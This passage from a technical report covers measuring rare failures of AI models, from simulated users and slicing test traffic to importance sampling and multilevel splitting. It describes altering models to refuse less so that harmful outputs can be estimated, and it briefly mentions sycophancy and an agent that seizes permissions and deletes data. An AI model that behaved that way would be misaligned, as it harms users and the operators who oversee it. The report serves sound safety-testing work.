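One objection is that companies already measure their products in use, with A/B tests and other statistics. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks and repeat visits measure whether the product serves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's. For example, A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked favourable. Another objection is that tests of whole systems are expensive and hard to compare. They propose holding the scaffolding fixed across models and reporting exactly what it was.

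Deployment Simulation meets part of this demand because it uses real conversations and tries to reproduce the live product's software. But the forecasts for GPT-5.6 cover what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards act, and some of those safeguards block harmful replies, so the forecasts may overstate how many reach users. The forecasts also stop after one reply, so they cannot show whether a user followed bad advice, noticed the mistake or asked again.

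### Simulated users

To test longer conversations without real people, evaluators increasingly use a language model to write the user's side. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compares these simulated users with real people on τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests such as returning an order to a shop. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the right state and the user gets the necessary information.

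GPT-4o's success rate as the agent on 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing the simulated customer can thus produce a difference that readers would normally attribute to the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then sorted tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks at each of the six levels from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted the same tasks through a chat window. The researchers measured the mismatch as the weighted average gap between the two success rates:

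error = Σ (share of human attempts at the level) × |success with people − success with simulated users|

For Americans, the error was 15.1 points, most of which would not show in the averages alone. Simulated customers averaged 50% success on these tasks, because of how the researchers chose them, and Americans averaged 45.2%. But on tasks where the simulated customers always failed, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks where the simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, people succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

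Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect simulated users. The researchers chose the hardest tasks because the agent had failed all five attempts, and some of those failures were bad luck, so a second set of attempts would probably go better. The same effect lowers the results for tasks that had looked easy. It cannot explain why the error differed between groups of people who did the same tasks:

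| Participants | Success rate | Error of simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent worked less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users also predicted these speakers' experience less accurately. The gap in success between the two American groups grew with age, reaching almost 19 points among people over 55. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Simulated users also asked more questions and were more polite than real people, which may give the agent more chances to correct a misunderstanding.

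The study used one old agent and 18 shopping tasks, so its exact numbers will not carry over to a hospital. A simulated nurse could still be unrealistic in similar ways, for example by always stating the patient's weight when a tired nurse would forget to.

Deployment Simulation avoids the problem by keeping the real user's words and stopping after one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues continued the conversations for several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. However, a single reply would be least likely to reveal failures that build up over a long conversation.

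## Does splitting an evaluation more finely keep rare, serious failures in view?

Even a test built from real conversations can miss a rare failure. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, for example, can miss failures that occur in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Splitting the test traffic into smaller slices may not reveal such failures, because each slice holds fewer cases. If an evaluator knew the model's true failure rates, finer slices could only make a rare failure easier to see.

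### What refinement does to true rates

Suppose an evaluator splits a slice with failure rate p into smaller slices. These have failure rates p₁, p₂, … and contain shares v₁, v₂, … of the original slice's messages, where the shares add up to 1.

1. By the identity for averages, p = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …, so the overall rate doesn't change.
2. No rate in that sum is higher than the largest one, so p ≤ (v₁ + v₂ + …) × largest rate = largest rate.

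The worst of the smaller slices therefore has a failure rate at least as high as the slice it came from, so splitting can only raise the worst rate in the whole evaluation or leave it unchanged. It stays unchanged if the failures are spread evenly across the smaller slices. The same proof works for severity if average harm per message replaces the failure rate.

For example, suppose a model recommends a lethal dose once in 100,000 messages, and only when someone asks about a child's dose. If it does so only when the child's weight is in pounds, the rate rises with each split:

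| Slice | Share of traffic | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Children's doses | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Children's doses, weight in pounds | 0.1% | 1 in 100 |

Share times rate is the same in every row, so no failures have gone missing.

### What happens in a test

A random test of 10,000 messages should contain 0.1 of these failures on average, and about 90% of such tests contain none. Only about 100 of the messages concern children's doses, and sorting the results into slices afterwards can't reveal failures that aren't in the sample.

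If the evaluator draws all 10,000 messages from the children's-dose slice, they would expect ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. Ten failures is a rate of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying by the slice's 1% share of traffic gives 1 in 100,000, the correct overall rate. With ten failures, the 95% interval for the overall rate is still wide, from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000.

Under the *rule of three*, a test that finds no failures in n cases implies a true failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. In drug safety, the rule sets an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article for drug-safety specialists, notes that the rule also applies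 to subgroups such as age groups.

So 10,000 messages without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, a limit 30 times the true rate in the example. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the lethal dose at least once needs about 300,000 random messages.

If the evaluator divides the traffic into 100 slices of equal size, tests 10,000 messages from each, and finds no failures, the failure rate in any one slice is below 3 in 10,000. The overall rate is below 3 in a million, because the slices together contain a million tested messages. The two limits are consistent, because a failure that occurs 3 times in 10,000 within 1% of the traffic occurs 3 times in a million overall.

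The 95% confidence applies to each slice separately. To be 95% confident about all 100 slices at once, the evaluator has to allow each one only a 0.05% chance of error, instead of 5%, which raises the limit per slice to 7.6 in 10,000. Showing that the failure rate in every slice is below 3 in a million would take at least 100 million messages.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, puts a general price on guarantees of this kind. If a slice has a share m of the traffic and the test samples at random, the whole test must be 1/m times as large as the slice needs, so a guarantee for 1% of the traffic costs 100 times the slice's own test. An overall limit is much cheaper to check, but a bad slice can hide under it whenever its share is below

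(limit − rate elsewhere) / (rate in the slice − rate elsewhere).

The hospital's model A gets 5% of routine questions and 50% of dose questions wrong. It would meet an overall error limit of 10% as long as dose questions made up less than 11% of the total.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a worse one. The table compares a model that fails at a given rate with one that fails half as often, using 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench:

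| Worse model's failure rate | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 to 1 for the safer model | 7 to 1 for the safer model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the worse model |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the worse model |

A test with no failures is strong evidence that a model is better if the worse model fails 1 time in 100, but almost no evidence if the worse model fails 1 time in 10,000. At the 1 in 100 rate, even one failure is fewer than we would expect from the worse model.

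Enlarging the test is an inefficient remedy. Kaur points out that far fewer trials are needed when safe and unsafe models behave very differently on the test. If a skilled attack would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, a single failed attack is nine times as likely if the model is safe. With ordinary prompts that make the unsafe model fail once in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence.

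### Oversampling and correcting for it

Drawing extra cases from a risky slice and then scaling the result back down is a simple form of oversampling with correction. Pinterest uses a more gradual version every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it works:

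1. Existing safety models give each post a risk score.
2. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to its views times its risk score, plus a small amount so that no post has a zero chance.
3. A language model, which the company checks against human reviewers, decides whether each drawn post breaks the rules.
4. Each post's contribution to the estimate is divided by its chance of being drawn.

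Because of the last step, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. For the same labelling budget, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Too much oversampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged. The lethal-dose example shows why. If the evaluator draws 9,900 messages about children's doses and 100 from the rest of the traffic, each failure among the 9,900 adds 0.1 per 100,000 to the estimated overall rate, but each failure among the 100 adds 990 per 100,000.

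In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest drawing a fixed share of tests from the ordinary mix. If that share is a tenth, no failure can count more than ten times as much as it would in a plain random test.

Even a sensible compromise leaves most of the traffic poorly tested. With 5,000 messages about children's doses and 5,000 from the rest of the traffic, the evaluator would almost certainly find the lethal doses. But if the second sample contained no failures, the evaluator could conclude only that the failure rate in the rest of the traffic is below 60 per 100,000. To estimate an overall rate of 1 per 100,000, the evaluator would need some other reason to believe that the failure happens only with children's doses.

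### Dividing a test budget

The best way to divide a fixed number of tests depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the most precise average, the classical answer is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) uses as its starting point. Each slice gets tests in proportion to

size of the slice × standard deviation within the slice.

A larger slice has more influence on the average, and a slice whose results vary more needs more tests to estimate precisely. For pass/fail results with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest at 50% and close to zero when failures are rare.

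Suppose the hospital has 1,000 questions with which to test model A, and 2% of real questions are about doses. In the last row, it counts a dose error as ten routine errors and wants to find as much harm as possible:

| Aim | Routine questions | Dose questions | 95% interval on the dose score | Expected dose errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match real use | 980 | 20 | ±22 points | 10 |
| Most precise average | 955 | 45 | ±15 points | 22 |
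| Most harm found | 0 | 1,000 | ±3 points | 500 |

The conflict is sharper for rare failures. Suppose the lethal dose is the model's only mistake in the children's-dose slice, and the model gets 5% of everything else wrong. The most precise estimate of the average then uses only about 15 of 10,000 messages from that slice, compared with 100 in a random sample. The model almost never fails there, so the slice adds little uncertainty to the average.

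The gain in precision can also be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) grouped questions by how uncertain a second model was about the answers. Splitting the tests in proportion to group size reduced the average squared error to 91% of its level under plain random sampling, and an approximate Neyman split reduced it to about 84%.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) instead allocates test runs to find failures. The study used 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline tasks and gave each task an impact score, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an action that can't be undone. The method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each task, based on the task's features and its results so far. Before each run, it draws a random rate from every task's range, multiplies it by the task's impact score,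 and picks the task with the highest result. Tasks with uncertain failure rates sometimes get a high draw, so the method keeps testing them.

With 50 runs, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 25% for running every task equally often. A simpler rule, which usually ran the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 82%. The advantage shrank as the number of runs grew, and equal allocation found 81% with 700 of the 824 runs.

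The scoring exaggerates how much the method discovers. It counts every failed run, so ten failures on the same booking task score the same as one failure on each of ten equally important tasks, even though a developer learns much more from the second set. A better measure would give less credit for each repeat.

### Re-running prompts that passed

Evaluators can keep splitting until each slice is a single prompt, whose failure rate is its elicitation probability. Running the same prompts more times makes an average only slightly more precise, but it can reveal failures that a few runs miss. A model that fails on a prompt 1% of the time will pass five runs in a row about 95% of the time.

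In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026), Broadwater and Broadwater measured how many such prompts a normal test misses. They ran two small models five times on each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and then 150 more times in a separate round.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
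| Unsafe replies in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that passed all 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The overall rates hardly moved, so five runs were enough to estimate them. They were not enough to show which prompts were dangerous.

Re-running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small statistical model on the first round to predict which passing prompts would fail later, based on each prompt's wording and meaning. Re-running only the 10% it ranked as riskiest found 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, did almost as well.

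The ranking helps decide where to look next, but low-ranked prompts can still fail. About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top 10% of the ranking. Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem either. An earlier study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), found failures in about 5.5% of replies at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word.

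Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the automatic judge. One of the researchers scored 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with it on 80%. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 4,000 at random, about 200 of the 5,610 prompts that Gemma passed would show a failure somewhere in 150 runs, close to the 214 observed. The ranking's success suggests that the failures aren't purely random, although a judge's mistakes can also follow a pattern.

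### When false alarms outnumber failures

The rarer a failure is, the more the grader's false alarms matter. Dobi and colleagues write the measured rate as

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where r is the share of real failures the grader catches and f is the share of sound replies it wrongly flags. If the true rate is 0.1% and f is also 0.1%, about half of all flags are false.

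Suppose a grader catches 90% of lethal doses and wrongly flags 1% of sound replies. For 10,000 messages from each slice in the earlier example, the expected results are:

| Messages drawn from | Real failures caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0.09 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Children's doses | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Children's doses, weight in pounds | 90 | 99 | 48% |

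Drawing from a finer slice makes the grader's flags much more useful, because real failures are more common there.

An evaluator who knows r and f can correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

For rare failures, this correction needs a very accurate value of f. In the children's-dose slice, a correction that assumes f is 1% gives the right answer of 0.1% if f really is 1%. If f is 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, and if f is 0.9%, the corrected rate is below zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of expert labels with a much larger set from the automatic judge, using the expert labels to estimate the judge's error rates. The expert labels have to include enough sound replies, because an f of 1% produces only about one false alarm in every 100 of them.

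*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the problem at MagicSchool, a company whose AI products serve teachers and pupils. Over six months, its automatic graders made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, but a second model confirmed only 6% of them. In one case, an upgrade to the grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate.

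The team rewrote the grading instructions to cover only clear failures, chose a judge model for each grader, and often required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. On a benchmark, the old graders raised 4,002 flags, 24 of them real, while the new ones raised 88, 43 of them real.

Requiring a judge's runs to agree can also hide real failures. If a judge catches a lethal dose 90% of the time and its runs are independent, three runs all catch it only 73% of the time. MagicSchool's new graders caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test, but its staff had written or selected those cases to be unmistakable. A dose that is wrong by a factor of two might be harder to spot. For failures this serious, it is safer to have a person review any reply flagged even once, at least in slices with few enough flagged replies for people to read them all.

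### Where finer slices don't help

Splitting an evaluation more finely can't concentrate failures if the slices are unrelated to what causes them. If the lethal doses depend on the units of weight but the evaluator splits messages by language, every language may have the same failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Slice-discovery methods search the results for a better split, but they need a test that already contains some failures.

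Some failures may have no common cause that a slice could capture. If a model gives a lethal dose once in 100,000 messages, whatever the kind of message, the evaluator can't do better than a random sample. Kaur calculates that with a budget of 100,000 prompts, even a result with no failures can't favour the safer model by 2 to 1 when the worse one's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. To assess rarer failures, an evaluator has to extrapolate from more common behaviour or simulate rare events.

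Evaluators can't sample extra cases of a use that doesn't appear in past data. deVadoss cites an earlier result that if testing misses a share ρ of real use and each failure counts as a loss of 1, the worst-case loss from a wrong decision is at least ρ/2 per message, however precise the testing is elsewhere. The hospital can't avoid this loss by forbidding the untested uses, because the model might have done well on them.

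Li and colleagues estimate a related quantity, the chance that the next task will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They build on the 1953 Good–Turing method, originally applied to animal species. If 5 of the first 100 animals a biologist sees are the only ones of their species seen so far, the chance that the next belongs to a new species is about 5%. Li and colleagues' version gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. A developer can check this limit after every test and stop testing as soon as it is low enough.

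They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The true chance of meeting a new kind of failure started at about 15%, and it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that this chance had fallen below 10%. A 10% limit is still far from a guarantee about events that happen once in 100,000 messages.

The method also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the failures. If all wrong doses count as one kind of failure, then after a harmless overdose of vitamin C, a lethal dose of morphine no longer counts as new. If every failure is its own kind, the chance of seeing a new kind never falls. The method also ignores severity, and Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

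## How can the rate of a failure be estimated when it never appears in the test?

If a test of 10,000 random messages contains no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. A chat service that answers a billion messages a day could meet that limit and still fail nearly 300,000 times a day. To estimate the rate more precisely without testing millions of messages, an evaluator needs information beyond the number of failures.

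Researchers have tried three ways to estimate the rate of a failure that never appears in the test. One is to measure how close each prompt comes to failing and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. Another is to sample from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. The third is to break the failure into a chain of less extreme events, each common enough to measure.

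Wu and Hilton (2024) began this work in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They chose a failure simple enough to count, which occurs when a random input makes one particular token the model's most likely next token. Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could run about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and get reference rates as low as 1 in a billion. They tried to estimate those rates from far fewer inputs. On one of the models, two methods that searched for triggering inputs had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3 (lower is better). The best method that extrapolated from ordinary inputs scored 3.8, and guessing the same rate every time scored 6.5.

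### Extending a line through the worst prompts

Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most likely token, so an input either failed or passed. Chatbots choose partly by chance, and a prompt that passed every run in a test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failing:

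1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Rank the prompts. In a test of 1,000, the highest score estimates the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, the second highest the level that one in 500 reaches, and so on.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to ψ against ln n, where "one in n" is the share of prompts that reach each score.
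5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of only three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the share of prompts with a score above x is about

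S(x) = e^(−(x − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants. At the score that one prompt in n reaches, S(x) = 1/n. Taking logarithms gives −ln n = −(x − μ)/β, and therefore

x = μ + β ln n.

Jones and colleagues write the same line as ln S = ax + b, where a is negative, which gives x = −(ln n + b)/a. Their printed formula has ln n − b in place of ln n + b, apparently a sign error.

Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the worst 0.1% have at least 0.01. The line through these two points gives the other two rows:

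| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.05 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each row adds about 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. With the printed sign, the forecast for one prompt in 10,000 would be 0.99 instead of 0.05. The double logarithm also keeps the forecasts below 1. Because p rises tenfold between the first two rows, a straight line through ln p would give a probability of 1 at one prompt in 100,000 and 10 at one in a million.

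If a service answers 100,000 such prompts once each, the worst prompt has a 13% chance of failing, but the 1,000 worst together should produce about five failures. In a test that runs 1,000 prompts once each, the evaluator would probably see no failures from the ten worst, which would produce 0.05 on average.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024 and earlier, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test set to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which simulated deployment.

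The forecasts, made by fitting a line to the top ten scores, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, so fitting the line has an advantage.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Mistaking a failure probability of 1 in a billion for 1 in a million is an error of three orders of magnitude, although a prompt with either probability is unlikely to fail on its own.

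For deployments of 10,000 prompts, increasing the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3. In a test of 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are not very extreme, since they make up the top tenth.

The researchers also tested whether the method could answer a question the hospital might ask: how many prompts will fail routinely when none in the test did? They forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold, for thresholds from 10% to 90%, using only test sets in which too few prompts had crossed the threshold to measure the share directly. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve.

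In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues chose one harmful sentence for each substance and used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to write exactly that sentence, or a key word in it. The calculation needs only one pass through the model, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku ran each prompt 100 to 500 times and counted the replies that contained the key word. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half its runs. Counting runs also introduces a bias, because some prompts reach the top ten partly by luck. Their measured probabilities are therefore too high on average, like the error rate of the worst-looking slice in a search.

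The most important assumption is that prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution. It held here because the simulated deployments drew their prompts from the same generator as the test. In the hospital, the lethal dose might occur only when someone gives a child's weight in pounds, which happens in one message out of 1,000. A test of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no such message, and the line would then be fitted to ten prompts that fail for other reasons or hardly fail at all. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the tail, and that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

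### Sampling from an altered model

If a prompt elicits a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator has to run it about a million times to estimate that probability by counting failures with a relative standard error of 10%. Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, reduces the number of runs needed by drawing replies from a model that fails more often.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully as

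estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(reply) / q(reply)] × h(reply).

The sum covers k replies from an altered copy of the model. For each one, p is the probability that the original model writes exactly that reply, q is the same probability for the altered copy, and h is 1 if a judge model labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. Each reply's weight is p/q, so if the altered copy writes a reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance gets a weight of 1/1,000. Pinterest corrects for its oversampled posts in the same way, but here the evaluator oversamples replies to a single prompt.

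How well this works depends on the altered copy. Suppose the hospital's model recommends a lethal dose in 1 reply out of 10,000 to a certain prompt. Half of these replies misplace a decimal point and half confuse pounds with kilograms. For simplicity, treat each mistake as one possible reply:

| Mistake | Original model | Good copy | Weight | Poor copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal point | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
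| Units | 0.00005 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.0000005 | 100 |

About 250 of the good copy's 500 replies contain a lethal dose, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The poor copy fails just as often but almost never confuses the units. Its 500 replies usually give an estimate of 0.00005, half the true rate. In about one of every 4,000 runs of the whole procedure, a unit mistake appears and the estimate jumps to 0.2. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run with the poor copy gives a wrong estimate whether or not a unit mistake appears.

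Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two things that a good copy must do. With N replies, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the copy's replies that fail, and D measures how unevenly the copy amplifies the different ways of failing. D is zero if it makes all of them more likely by the same factor. Both copies in the example have r = 0.5, but D is 0 for the good one and about 250,000 for the poor one. The poor copy's variance is therefore about 50 times that of 500 ordinary runs of the original model.

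Weights are especially unstable for long replies, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the copy is 10% less likely than the original to choose each token of a 100-token reply, its weight is (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000.

Evaluators often check for this with the effective sample size, which falls when a few replies have most of the weight. The check can't detect failures that the copy never produced. In a typical sample from the poor copy, every lethal dose involves a decimal point and has the same weight, so the check gives a perfect score although half the risk is missing. Yang and colleagues note the same limit in their own method, and use the effective sample size to guide training but not to certify the result.

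Angell and colleagues create their copies by adjusting the model's internal activations while it writes, which makes refusals less common. A stronger adjustment produces more failures but makes the copy less like the original, so they use 10% of the prompts to search for the setting with the least variance. They also blend the original's probabilities for each token into the copy's. This prevents infinite weights, but the weights can still be very large because the ratios multiply over a long reply.

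One study tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models out of refusing. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless. But it flagged Olmo's replies to only 17.9% of the requests, so if it treats all the models alike, its false-alarm rate is at most about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could account for only a small part of Llama's result.

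Importance sampling matched the rates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. The reference values came from 10,000 replies per request, and a sample that size would miss a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 37% of the time. The researchers excluded requests with no harmful reply in the reference sample. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far below what they could check.

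When another model reworded the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The estimate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond when many users ask the same question in different words.

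Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability among unseen prompts. If a share F of prompts have probabilities at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, the chance is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, and the forecasts for the other 70% were accurate. This was an easy test, because the random split almost certainly put different wordings of the same request in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

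### Estimating rates down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues build and tune their altered copy using examples of the failure, which is a problem if nobody has seen one. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy for each failure, using a signal that is easier to observe. For an agent that gains unauthorized permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be how likely it is to issue a delete command at all. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and the penalty's strength adjusts automatically when the weights become too uneven.

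For their main test, Yang and colleagues needed events whose true rates they could calculate, so they chose the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose, so each ordinary run helps to estimate the rate for every token in the vocabulary. This gave precise reference rates down to about 1 in a billion for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, both small models by current standards.

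With 128 replies from the retrained copy, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. For 50-token replies, the method needed about 1,100 replies to get within a factor of ten for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, while direct sampling needed 92 million.

Each copy takes 38,400 replies to train, so the method pays off only for rare events. These are results for three words that had to appear in a given order, with savings relative to direct sampling:

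| True rate | Fewer replies, after training | Saving in total computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 12 times | none (59 times more expensive) |
| 1 in 9,700 | 113 times | none (2.4 times more expensive) |
| 1 in 33,000 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

When the three words could appear in any order, the compute needed fell by a factor of at most 11. The copy then has to cover more ways for the event to happen, and real failures can happen in many more ways still. Whether an agent deletes a database, for example, depends on the meaning of a long sequence of actions, and no one can calculate the true rate to check an estimate against.

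### Reaching the failure in steps

Importance sampling needs the model's token probabilities, and these two methods also need access to its internals, so the hospital can't use them on a commercial model. Multilevel splitting can work with prompts and replies alone.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduce a version of it called RareTrap, and use it to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long reply, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens. The probability of reaching it is a product:

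P(20,000) = P(878) × P(1,719 given 878) × P(8,118 given 1,719) × P(20,000 given 8,118),

where P(878) is the chance that a reply has at least 878 tokens, and P(1,719 given 878) is the chance that it reaches 1,719 tokens if it has already reached 878. The identity holds for any intermediate lengths. RareTrap chooses them as it goes:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and find the length that the longest 10% of replies reach. For Sonnet this was 878 tokens.
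2. Keep the 100 prompts behind those replies and produce 900 more by making small random changes to them, undoing any change that brings the reply below 878 tokens.
3. Find the length that the longest 10% of this new set reach, and repeat.
4. When at least 10% of a set reach the target, count them.

The method chose the lengths so that the first three factors would each be 0.1. The last was about 0.335, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts. Among 3,700 independent random prompts, only about one reply would have reached 20,000 tokens.

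Six levels would be enough to estimate a rate of 1 in a million with 5,500 prompts. The accuracy of that estimate is uncertain, since every level adds error and the new prompts resemble those they came from. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the direct sample's 95% interval. They make no claims about accuracy for rates much lower than the ones in those cases.

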